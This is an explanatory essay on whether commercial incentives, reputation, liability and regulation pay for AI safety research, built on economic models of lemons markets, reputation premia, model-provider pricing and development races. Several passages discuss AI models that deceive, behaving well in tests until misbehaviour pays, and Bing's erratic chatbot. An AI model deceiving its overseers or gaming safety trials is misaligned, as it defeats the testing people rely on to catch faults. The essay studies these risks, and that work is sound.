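# Do Markets Pay for Safety When a Technology Reaches Consumers First?

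## The claim, its terms and the main positions

Companies that sell a new technology have their own reasons to make it safe, but people who study technology disagree about how far those reasons extend. A chatbot that insults a customer costs its maker sales because the customer notices, complains and can quickly switch to a rival. The same chatbot might help a swindler write a convincing email to someone who has never used it. That person has no subscription to cancel and may never learn that a chatbot was involved, so the maker may lose nothing.

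The disagreement is liveliest over artificial intelligence, partly because so many people took it up so quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, puts the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. An optimist can build on that popularity to argue that new technologies reach ordinary buyers first, because they are easy to reach, and that their complaints teach companies how to make the technology safe. On this view, companies then fund the safety research they need because unsafe products do not sell. Cars, electrical goods, batteries, software and social media offer older evidence on whether this happens.

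*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, summarises the standard economic reasoning behind the optimism. If buyers know how dangerous a product is, they will refuse it or pay less for it, and a company that expects repeat business will find safety worth the cost. Liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused) and regulation add pressure where buyers lack this knowledge. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield doubted that these incentives were strong enough for AI, because buyers cannot inspect a large machine-learning model, just as they cannot inspect the software that flies an airliner, and because a company that hopes to gain by being first loses more when it stops to test.

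### Terms

Consumer-first entry means that a technology is first widely used in products that individuals buy or use directly, with little cost, approval or integration work. The definition requires wide use because a laboratory or an army may have a working version years before consumers do. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, fits the definition because anyone with a browser could use it for free. An office worker using it without consulting the IT department also counts, because nobody had to approve or install anything.

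Safety work is any effort to reduce harm from a technology, from product testing to basic research. Safety research is the part of safety work that produces new knowledge about hazards or how to prevent them. For example, a company does safety work when it runs a familiar test on every model before release, and safety research when it finds out why some models pass the test and misbehave afterwards.

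Safeguards can be well understood without being widely used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse imagery as fairly mature. Protection is limited because companies have not standardised and adopted the known safeguards, and because users can remove some of them.

A company that funds research pays in advance, whether or not the research succeeds, and once the result is public its rivals can use it for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, gives these as two reasons to suspect that exploratory safety research is in short supply. It also argues that insurers would not fill the whole gap, because they have no reason to fund research into speculative ways of building future systems if it has no bearing on the products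 their policyholders already sell.

Third-party harm, which economists call a negative externality, is harm to people who neither made nor bought the product. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A car that cannot stop endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it. The driver's self-interest also protects pedestrians, because the same repair makes both safer. In the case of the swindler's email, the customer's self-interest does not protect the victim, because the customer is satisfied with the product and wants the harm.

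Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This definition leaves out third parties, so a model that helps a swindler defraud people is aligned with him. Dai (2023) makes this point in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, and adds that intentions are often unclear or disputed. Even if companies fund alignment research generously, it therefore addresses only some of the harm that safety work is meant to reduce.

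A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, where "general-purpose" means able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Each generation brings new frontier models, so some of their hazards are new to everyone, and customers have had no chance to learn about them.

### A claim in three parts

The optimist's argument combines three claims, about entry, shaping and funding, and any one of them could be true even if the other two are false.

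The entry claim is that, historically, technologies tend to reach the world through consumer products that are easy to adopt. Such products should spread first because they face less friction. A person can try a free app in a minute, while a hospital has to approve it, connect it to old systems, train the staff and take responsibility for errors. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, find that AI has indeed spread slowly in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

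The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks new technologies usually reach consumers last. *Power to the people* (Karpathy, 2025) lists electricity, cryptography, computers, flight, the internet and GPS as technologies that started with governments or armies, then spread to corporations and finally to individuals. He considers language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, a dramatic exception and gives three reasons. First, a chatbot has passable knowledge of nearly everything, which helps a person with one speciality more than a firm that already employs lawyers, engineers and analysts. Second, organisations face tangled systems, legal duties and a smaller margin for error. Third, they are slow to change their habits. If Karpathy is right about the past, AI's route to market is rare and there are few precedents for its effects.

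According to the shaping claim, the order in which a technology enters its markets determines which safety practices develop. Early users run into particular failures, and engineers fix the ones they hear about. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations soon after its launch in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that its developers evidently had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns, but members of the public did so immediately. Hospital buyers would have found different faults and asked for different evidence of safety. This part of the claim is hard to test because the same technology can't be introduced again to different buyers first. The closest substitute is to compare technologies that entered their markets in different orders, but those technologies also differ in many other ways.

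The funding claim is that commercial incentives then pay for the safety research that is needed. Hardly anyone denies that companies pay for some safety research. The dispute is over whether they pay for enough, and for the kinds that would prevent the worst harm. The claim also requires the motive to be commercial, and a company may instead fund safety research because its founders are frightened, its staff insist or a law requires it. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit, but they say they do not find this assumption plausible. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence for the funding claim unless we know why the company spends the money.

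One part of the claim can be true while another is false. AI's route to market could be historically unusual and still explain its safety practices. Consumers could thoroughly shape those practices while research on hazards they never see goes unfunded.

### Why a company might pay to solve alignment

Aschenbrenner (2023) wrote *Want to win the AGI race?* for people who mainly want to build powerful AI quickly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He argues that even developers with no particular interest in safety should invest in alignment, because without it they will not be able to release what they have built.

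Aschenbrenner's argument begins with a forecast that society will start to worry about AI as suddenly as it did about covid. In February 2020 hardly anyone in the United States seemed worried about covid, and a few weeks later the country was in lockdown. As AI grows more powerful, he expects journalists, employees, company boards and the national security establishment all to put pressure on developers. He doubts that a board would approve a release while newspapers were reporting that many serious experts thought it could start hurting people. He also argues that a developer could not deploy a system that people widely believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and asks the reader to imagine submitting a drug with the same risk to the Food and Drug Administration.

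Developers correct today's models by having people supervise them, but people cannot supervise work they cannot follow, such as 100,000 lines of code too complicated for any human to understand. A developer with a superhuman model would therefore have no convincing way to show that it was safe. Alignment then becomes the "binding constraint", the scarce input that limits how much the developer can deploy. The argument does not depend on a risk of extinction, since a model that its maker cannot reliably keep from breaking the law would also be hard to deploy across an economy. Aschenbrenner thinks a solution would be enormously valuable even if unsolved alignment blocked release in only half of possible futures.

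Most of the pressure for safety in Aschenbrenner's argument comes from the public, boards and the state rather than from buyers, so the argument could hold even if buyers cared nothing for safety. It is also as much advice as prediction. Aschenbrenner thought in 2023 that companies were investing far too little in alignment, so the incentive he described had not yet led them to invest enough. In a footnote, he wonders whether valuable alignment methods would become trade secrets. Secrecy would reduce the copying that discourages research, but rivals' models would not benefit from the methods.

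One objection in the comments on the post is that sales reward a system that appears to do what users want, and customers can't tell it from one that really does so and will keep doing so as it becomes more capable. Commercial pressure would reduce embarrassments like Bing's, largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. It would do much less for research on deception, where a model behaves well only until it has something to gain by behaving badly. Companies that solved only the problems blocking sales might then fool themselves, and everyone else, into thinking their systems were safe. On this view, outside effort should go to research without a direct commercial payoff, because research with one is the least likely to run short of money.

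Other readers replied that this mistakes the source of the pressure, because governments, journalists and experts could insist on tests that a model would not pass through good manners alone. This would work only if the experts understand the risks, officials listen to the right experts, and the state has a legal way to stop a release. One reader thought that governments would eventually have to regulate the development of models as well as their release, which would be much harder.

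Many specialists now accept part of Aschenbrenner's case. Casper and Mindermann, summarising a meeting in May 2026, report that doubts about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. On that account, safety has commercial value. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers face stronger incentives and more accountability.

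Some companies make the optimistic case about themselves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks safety helps sell AI to businesses. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports his reasoning that business customers value trust and reliability, whereas consumer companies tend to end up making money from attention and so gain by making their products addictive. A manager at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they thought its models were more secure. Amodei has an obvious interest in the argument, since businesses are Anthropic's main market. If he is right, though, consumer-first entry weakens the funding claim, because the technology first reaches the customers who reward safety least.

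Businesses' demand for safety may also fail to reach the company that builds the model. In a formal analysis, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that competing firms that build products on a model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, while the model's provider may invest too little.

### Customers, law and ordinary accidents

Some writers expect customers and law to shape the values of AI systems more than developers' intentions will. Companies that ignore what customers want generally lose them to more responsive competitors, and every company has to work within the law. These forces already shaped commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and the writers see no strong reason for that to change.

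Proponents of continuity expect AI to become more general gradually, with customers and regulators involved throughout. They don't expect a separate second stage, after the market has governed today's limited AI, in which a qualitatively different general AI arrives with values that depend almost entirely on the first team to build it. In their view, the character of a laboratory's leader therefore matters less than the design of markets and institutions.

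They concede that training AI is so expensive that a few firms may dominate, which would weaken the threat of losing customers. They also concede that a government might take over development, and that developers might grow rich enough to bend the rules. A more important limit for the funding claim is that the argument assumes somebody has already solved the technical problem of alignment, and addresses only whose wishes an aligned system will then serve. It does not explain who pays for the solution.

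Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform the economy, but slowly and through institutions that people control. In many cases, they expect market forces to give developers and deployers enough incentive to prevent accidents, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Where market incentives fall short, they look to safety regulation.

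Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, known for caution, leads the field in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes. Regulators also contributed, since losing its licence was a large part of Cruise's decline, so the example is better evidence that markets and regulation together reward safety than that markets do so alone.

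The essay also specifies where markets fail. Companies neglect safety when the harm falls on others and when buyers or workers cannot judge the danger, as happened in American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines until regulation changed the incentives. Social media is the essay's modern example. After a car crash, it is fairly easy to tell what failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Tracing a social harm to a recommendation algorithm is harder, and researchers still argue over the evidence. The authors expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

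Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Aschenbrenner about catastrophic misalignment. They call it a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved itself on lesser ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail those earlier trials. A deceptive system, however, could behave well in order to pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and during deployment with AI's help. The commenters on Aschenbrenner's post thought it was exactly the problem that commercial pressure would not lead companies to address. Much of the disagreement about markets depends on this point, because early trials can push a company to fix a fault only if they reveal it.

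### What customer demand selects

Dai accepts that money reaches alignment research but worries about how it affects the work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may sincerely want to prevent disaster, but they also have products to sell, and this "financial sidequest" tends to turn alignment work into product development in disguise. Dai's main example is RLHF. Product designers were asking focus groups which version they preferred long before anyone trained a language model that way.

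In this account, the distortion affects both which values developers choose and how deeply training instils them. It is easier to specify what makes a chatbot generally useful than what would prevent catastrophic harm, and easier to average people's preferences than to deal with serious disagreement among them. Training on human preferences also works on the surface of the conversation, so it produces a chatbot that sounds good, which may or may not be good. Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude, both trained to avoid offensive language, to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One named her "Mei Ling" and the other "Mei Chen", and both described her as shy, studious and diligent. These are only two answers to one question, but they show how an unwelcome association can persist beneath polite wording.

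Dai objects that the major directions in alignment research happen to be the ones that improve the product, but does not consider the research worthless or ask companies to stop it. Dai also sees the danger differently from the commenters, being sceptical of much talk of extinction and more concerned about people handing consequential decisions to algorithms. The two criticisms still lead to similar expectations about where a company's research money goes.

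### What each position predicts

Some evidence, such as the politeness of chatbots, fits every position and so does not help us choose between them. Under all of them, we would expect companies to work hard to stop chatbots from insulting customers. The useful cases are those where customers cannot see the hazard, someone other than the customer is harmed, or the safe choice would lose the company a sale.

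| Position | What one would expect to find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: alignment limits deployment | Developers hold models back because they cannot show them to be aligned, and spend more on alignment as models grow stronger | Developers release models amid open doubts about alignment and lose neither customers nor permission |
| Commenters' objection: sales reward the appearance of safety | Models that please users turn out to have serious faults that only deeper tests reveal | Methods that companies developed to win customers also remove the hidden faults |
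| Amodei: business customers reward safety | Business buyers pay more for safer models, and their suppliers do more safety work than consumer companies do | Business buyers switch to cheaper models whatever their safety record |
| Continuity: customers and law outweigh developers' values | Companies with different founding ideals, facing the same customers and laws, end up with models that behave alike | Their models go on differing in line with the founders' beliefs |
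| Narayanan and Kapoor: markets often suffice for accidents | Companies pay heavily for harm that people can trace to a product, and lightly for diffuse harm until regulators act | Traceable accidents cost companies little, or dangerous systems pass every early trial |
| Dai: demand distorts the choice of problems | Company research clusters around problems whose solution improves a product | Companies sustain large research programmes on hazards with no bearing on sales |

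## Economic models of when a firm pays for safety

Buyers can reward a safe product only if they can tell it from a dangerous one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed what may happen when they cannot, using the example of the used-car market, where the owner knows from experience how good the car is and the buyer does not.

Suppose that the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, average quality drops to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price, the cars on offer are worth only three-quarters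 of that price to buyers, so in this extreme case trade stops altogether.

Akerlof wrote about quality in general, but safety is often a quality that buyers can't see. A manufacturer that puts a safer battery in a phone can't charge more for the phone if buyers can't tell it from the others. Its extra spending slightly raises the average safety of all phones, and its rivals share the benefit. Akerlof lists several institutions that help. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a licence certifies competence, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying something else next time.

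### Reputation

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also made customers unrealistically well informed. In their model, once a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and never trust it again.

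Even these customers cannot keep a firm honest if its price only just covers its costs. The firm makes no profit from future sales, so it will cheat because it has nothing to lose if those sales disappear. Customers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality. Good products survive if they sell for more than they cost to make, and if the resulting stream of profit is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. The extra amount a trusted seller can charge is called its reputation premium, which it loses if customers catch it selling unsafe goods. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour.

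The size of the necessary premium depends heavily on how long a danger stays hidden. Let *p* be the price of a product, *s* the cost of making it safely and *u* the cost of making it unsafely. Buyers discover an unsafe product after *T* periods, and the interest rate per period is *r*. A firm that switches to the unsafe version saves *s* − *u* in each of the *T* periods before discovery. After that, it loses its profit of *p* − *s* in every period for ever. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the firm discounts both streams at the interest rate. Honesty pays if

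*p* − *s* ≥ (*s* − *u*) × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1).

Suppose the safe version costs 10, the unsafe version costs 8, and the interest rate is 10%. If buyers discover the danger after one period, the premium has to be at least 2 × 0.1, or 0.20. If discovery takes ten periods, the premium has to be at least about 3.19.

| Periods before buyers discover the danger | Premium needed | Lowest price at which honesty pays |
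|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10.20 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 11.22 |
| 10 | 3.19 | 13.19 |
| 20 | 11.45 | 21.45 |

With a delay of twenty periods, the premium is larger than the whole cost of making the product safely. Klein and Leffler point out that customers may decline to pay that much for assurance. If they do, customers knowingly buy the low-quality version, and the safe one is never made, even though it costs only 2 more to produce.

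The formula follows from Shapiro's 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, which he later revised for publication. Shapiro also considers features that are hard to detect even after purchase, such as safety features. If buyers have only a 10% chance of noticing the danger in each period, the average wait is ten periods, and the premium in the example has to be 2.00. This is less than the 3.19 needed for a fixed delay of ten periods, because a firm that cheats might be caught early and cannot count on ten periods of profit.

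Mass use by consumers therefore strengthens the incentive to fix some faults much more than others. Millions of users soon notice if a chatbot is insulting, so the delay *T* is short and even a thin profit margin is worth protecting. Mass use shortens the delay much less for the hidden deception that worried the commenters on Aschenbrenner's post.

A firm can earn the premium without having a monopoly. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has no reputation, so it has to sell its safe product at the price of an unsafe one until customers learn that it is safe. If that takes one period, the firm spends 10, charges 8 and loses 2. It then earns a premium of 0.20 per period forever, which at 10% interest is worth exactly the 2 it lost. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Shapiro describes the premium as compensation for the seller's investment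 in its reputation.

Klein and Leffler think firms also make such investments visible. An expensive sign with the company's name on it is worthless to anyone else, so it serves as collateral that the company loses if its customers leave. Heavy advertising can reassure buyers for the same reason, regardless of its content.

A minimum safety standard lowers the premium that buyers pay for a safe product. If regulators ban the version that costs 8 to make, and the worst legal version costs 9, a cheating firm saves 1 instead of 2. The premium for a ten-period delay then falls from 3.19 to 1.59. Buyers of the safe product gain even though the rule bans only less safe versions, while people who wanted the cheapest version lose. Shapiro finds that the best standard excludes some products that some customers would have chosen.

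Reputation also keeps a firm honest only if the firm expects future sales. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium can keep it honest in its last period. Customers will therefore pay only for minimum quality in that period, which leaves the firm nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain closing date does not have this effect. A firm that expects to grow needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future sales to lose. Most AI developers expect to grow, which supports the optimist's case. But a developer that expected a single breakthrough to settle the competition permanently would care much less about repeat business.

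Even when reputation rewards quality, it does so only after a lag. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that because of this lag, firms that choose their quality once and for all choose a lower level than they would if buyers were well informed. Theory gives only the conditions under which a penalty from buyers and investors would be large enough to make a firm pay for safety. How much they actually penalise dangerous products has to be measured.

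### Harm to strangers

So far the danger has been to the buyer. If the unsafe version injures only strangers, customers have no selfish reason to pay more for the safe version or to leave when they learn about the danger. The firm therefore has no reputation premium to lose, however quickly the danger is discovered. If it charges 10 to cover the cost of safety, a rival can sell the unsafe version for 8, and buyers who care only about themselves will choose the rival. Some buyers do care about strangers, and some will boycott a company over a scandal, but the firm's incentive to make the product safe is only as strong as their concern.

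Liability changes a firm's calculation by making it pay for the harm it causes. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, sets out the basic model. Let *x* be what an injurer spends on care, *h* the harm an accident does and *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, so its own expected cost is also *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* and it chooses the socially best level of care.

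Suppose each unsafe product has a 5% chance of doing 100 of harm to a stranger, and each safe one a 1% chance. Expected harm is then 5 for the unsafe product and 1 for the safe one. With liability included, the unsafe product costs the firm 13 and the safe one 11, so the firm makes the safe one even if customers won't pay more for it and don't know or care about the danger.

Most accident law instead uses negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the extra 2 of spending, the firm spends it and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Its price is then 10, although the full cost to society is 11. Shavell (1980) shows in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that this price is too low. His example is a taxi business whose drivers are all careful. The taxis still hit some pedestrians, and because fares do not include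 the cost of these accidents, people take too many taxis and too many pedestrians get hurt.

Negligence also gives companies a weak incentive to research hazards, because a court can punish a failure to take a precaution only if it can observe the failure and judge what the precaution was worth. Shavell's example of a precaution that courts struggle to assess is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A company's failure to investigate a hazard that nobody has yet described is at least as hard to judge. Strict liability covers such omissions because the court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was.

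Liability can help customers as well as strangers. Diners may know how often restaurants poison people on average but not which kitchens are clean. A restaurant then cannot charge more for a clean kitchen, so Shavell concludes that the market will leave all the kitchens too dirty. Under strict liability, restaurants clean their kitchens even if diners know nothing about the risk. Shavell adds that this holds only for harms that money can compensate, since people who underestimate a risk of death will still eat out too often.

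The argument also depends on victims suing and the firm being able to pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, counts these among four considerations that decide between liability and regulation, along with who knows more about the risk and what each system costs to run. In the running example, care costs 2 and lowers the expected harm by 4. If only 40% of victims sue, care saves the firm 1.60 in expected damages, so the firm does not pay for it. The firm also does not pay for care if every victim sues but it owns only 30. It can never lose more than 30, so reducing the chance of that loss by four percentage points saves it an expected 1.20.

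Insurance spreads the cost of a damages award that would ruin a company, but it can also weaken the company's motive to take care. An insurer can charge less to a company that has installed a safety device, because the device is easy to check. The quality of staff training is harder to check, so a fully insured company has less reason to train its staff well.

An AI company could escape paying for harm because a swindler's victim may not know whom to sue, or because a large enough disaster would exceed any company's assets. Regulators, however, often know less about the risk than the firm does. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulation can compel some care from firms that expect to escape paying, while liability encourages care that the regulator did not know to demand.

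### How much protection is worth buying

A firm that bears a loss will still limit what it spends to prevent it. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect its computer systems. They considered two classes of formula for how the chance of a breach falls as spending rises, both with diminishing returns. They found that in both classes a company should never spend more than about 37% (1/*e*) of the loss it would expect without extra protection.

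The reason is easiest to see if each unit of spending removes the same proportion of the remaining loss. If the expected loss starts at 100, spending *z* reduces it to 100 × *e*^(−*az*), where *a* measures how effective the protection is.

- If *a* is 0.01, the first unit of spending saves no more than it costs, and the company should spend nothing.
- If *a* is about 0.027, it should spend 37, which leaves an expected loss of 37.
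- If *a* is 0.1, it should spend 23, which leaves an expected loss of 10.

The company spends most when protection is moderately effective, because spending on poor protection is wasted and very good protection requires little spending. A company with a small safety budget may therefore have neglected the problem, found a cheap solution, or found no solution worth buying.

The 37% limit depends on gradually diminishing returns. If a safeguard costs 90 and eliminates an expected loss of 100, but half the safeguard would do nothing, the company should spend 90. Some safety research may be like this, since half a solution may be useless.

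The 37% limit also applies only to the company's own expected loss. Suppose a failure would do $1,000 of expected harm to the world, and the company would lose a tenth of that, $100, through lawsuits and lost customers. It should spend at most $37 to protect its profits, which is under 4% of the total harm. Gordon and Loeb's formula therefore gives no reason to think society should cap safety spending at 37% of the expected harm.

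### One model provider and many sellers

Many firms that sell AI products did not build the underlying model. Tsoy studies how this affects spending on safety in a market with one provider of a language model and several firms that use it, such as competing travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the damage to its reputation and any penalty, while the provider bears nothing directly.

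The companies act in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in the model's safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and their combined output determines prices.

Everyone looks ahead and maximises profit. Investment in safety means collecting data and training the model on it, for example by RLHF. Tsoy assumes that accidents become less frequent as the data accumulate, quickly at first and then more slowly, and uses a formula for this that is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. Each firm then adds

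*k*\* = max(0, *k*_m − *n*^ρ), where *k*_m = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *k*\* | Safety data that each firm adds |
| *n* | Safety data that the provider supplies, counting the model's baseline safety as 1 |
| ρ | How well the provider's data carry over to a firm's own task, between 0 and 1 |
| *n*^ρ | What the provider's data are worth to a firm, measured in the firm's own data |
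| *k*_m | The total at which a firm stops adding data |
| β | How quickly accidents fall as data accumulate |
| *b* | Cost of accidents per unit sold that more training could remove |
| *A* | How much profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by 1 |
| λ | What a firm pays for each item of data |

The "max" means a firm adds no data if the provider has already reached *k*_m. Otherwise, it adds data until one more item would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Firms add more if accidents are expensive (a high *b*), if high costs hurt their profits badly (a high *A*), or if data are cheap (a low λ).

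If β = 1 and *bA*/λ = 10,000, then *k*_m = √10,000 = 100. A firm adds 40 if the provider's data are worth 60 to it, and 20 if they are worth 80. The product is equally safe in both cases, because the firm cuts its own spending by the amount the provider contributes. The provider makes products safer only if its contribution exceeds 100.

General data are also less useful than data about a firm's own business. If ρ is 0.5, the provider needs 3,600 items to contribute 60 and 6,400 to contribute 80. But the provider has an advantage of scale, because the same data improve the product of every firm that uses the model.

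Bargaining determines how much of that advantage the provider can turn into money. Suppose an item of data costs each of ten firms 1, and the provider raises its contribution from 60 items to 80. Each firm saves 20, for a total of 200. If the firms pay a flat subscription and the provider's bargaining power lets it capture 30% of the gain, it collects an extra 60. The provider will therefore refuse to make the improvement if it costs 100, although the group as a whole would be better off by 100. The firms would collectively be willing to pay, but each bargains alone, after the provider has already invested.

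In this example, the provider's reluctance to invest in safety wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because the firms make up the missing investment at greater expense. When there are enough firms, the provider may make all the safety investment itself, and if it then invests too little, the products are less safe. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when firms pay a flat subscription than when they pay for each token (the small unit of text used to measure usage), because per-token charges discourage firms from using the model.

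Competing firms depart from what would be best for their industry for a different reason. When one travel agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it takes customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain to the agency but mostly a transfer within the industry. Firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, which is too much only from their shareholders' point of view.

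The size of the excess depends on how many competitors there are and how similar their products are. Tsoy measures similarity on a scale from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. With a similarity of 0.5 and a firm's stopping point held at 100, the formulas give these totals:

| Number of firms | Total that maximises industry profit | Total that firms choose | Total that maximises market welfare |
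|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 97 |

Market welfare here is the sum of firms' profits and the benefit consumers get from their purchases. With two firms, investment is below the level that maximizes welfare, and with ten it is slightly above. This doesn't show that adding competitors makes products safer, because the table holds the stopping point fixed. In the full model, a firm with more competitors sells less, has less profit at stake and stops sooner.

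Regulation does not backfire in Tsoy's model, but it may not make products safer. If the provider contributes 60 and each firm adds 40, finished products reach a safety level of 100, so a rule requiring 90 changes nothing. A rule requiring 120 makes products safer, and if the provider still contributes 60, each firm has to add 60 instead of 40. A requirement for the provider alone is weaker. If an auditor makes the provider raise its contribution from 60 to 80, the firms cut theirs from 40 to 20. This may still save money, but products become safer only if the provider is required to contribute more than 100.

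Fines for accidents raise *b*. With β = 1, making preventable accidents four times as expensive would double the firms' stopping point. Subsidies lower the cost of data at taxpayers' expense. Very strict rules can make firms give up the model or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement throughout, so a company can pass an audit only if it is as safe as the rule requires.

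The paper's analysis of liability is relevant to proposals to make AI developers pay for accidents. If a law only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and investment in safety does not change. Liability for harm that neither had to pay for before can increase investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces investment. Overall, investment rises if training can prevent most of the accidents and falls if it cannot.

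Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The analysis therefore has little bearing on a deceptive model that passes every test, or on a single accident that bankrupts the provider. It is also more about safety work than safety research, because Tsoy assumes the companies already know what to do and choose only how much of it to buy.

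The main measure of welfare excludes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix includes this harm, but doing so does not always raise the best level of investment. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and if training can't prevent most accidents, the added sales may do more harm than the extra training prevents. The analysis counts harm to strangers only to the extent that firms bear it through fines or lost reputation. The finding that competition encourages safety therefore assumes that someone already penalizes firms for being unsafe.

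### Races

Competition has the opposite effect if safety slows a company down and the prize goes to whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its progress is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the most progress wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%.

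The winning team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI is safe, and each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity". If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy to see a rival succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than disaster.

In an example where two teams know each other's capabilities, one is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to it, and losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it chooses the lower safety level and wins. If the leader chooses 0.4, the other team has to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more to it than losing. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore 0.4, its lead divided by the enmity, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity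 were 0.2, the leader could choose complete safety and still win.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on cutting corners than on skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams that know they are close in capability have a strong reason to cut safety, while a team without this information has to choose for the average case.

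The race model leaves out customers, courts and any prize for second place. Real AI companies sell products for years before any race is decided, which, according to the reputation models, should restrain them from neglecting safety. The race model better describes a company that values being first far more than its current sales.

Askell and colleagues use a less extreme model, treating responsible AI development as a collective action problem in which all companies would prefer a careful industry but each is tempted to hurry. Suppose that two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both hurry. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its rival gets 2. A company then does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If a company that hurries while its rival is careful gets 4 instead of 2, each company does better by hurrying whatever the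 other does.

According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other to do so, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if they alone are careful, gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and expect to suffer if everyone hurries. The researchers recommend correcting the false belief that a race is inevitable, working together on shared safety problems, opening development to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. These measures change the payoffs or the companies' beliefs about each other, so they could work even on managers who care only about profit.

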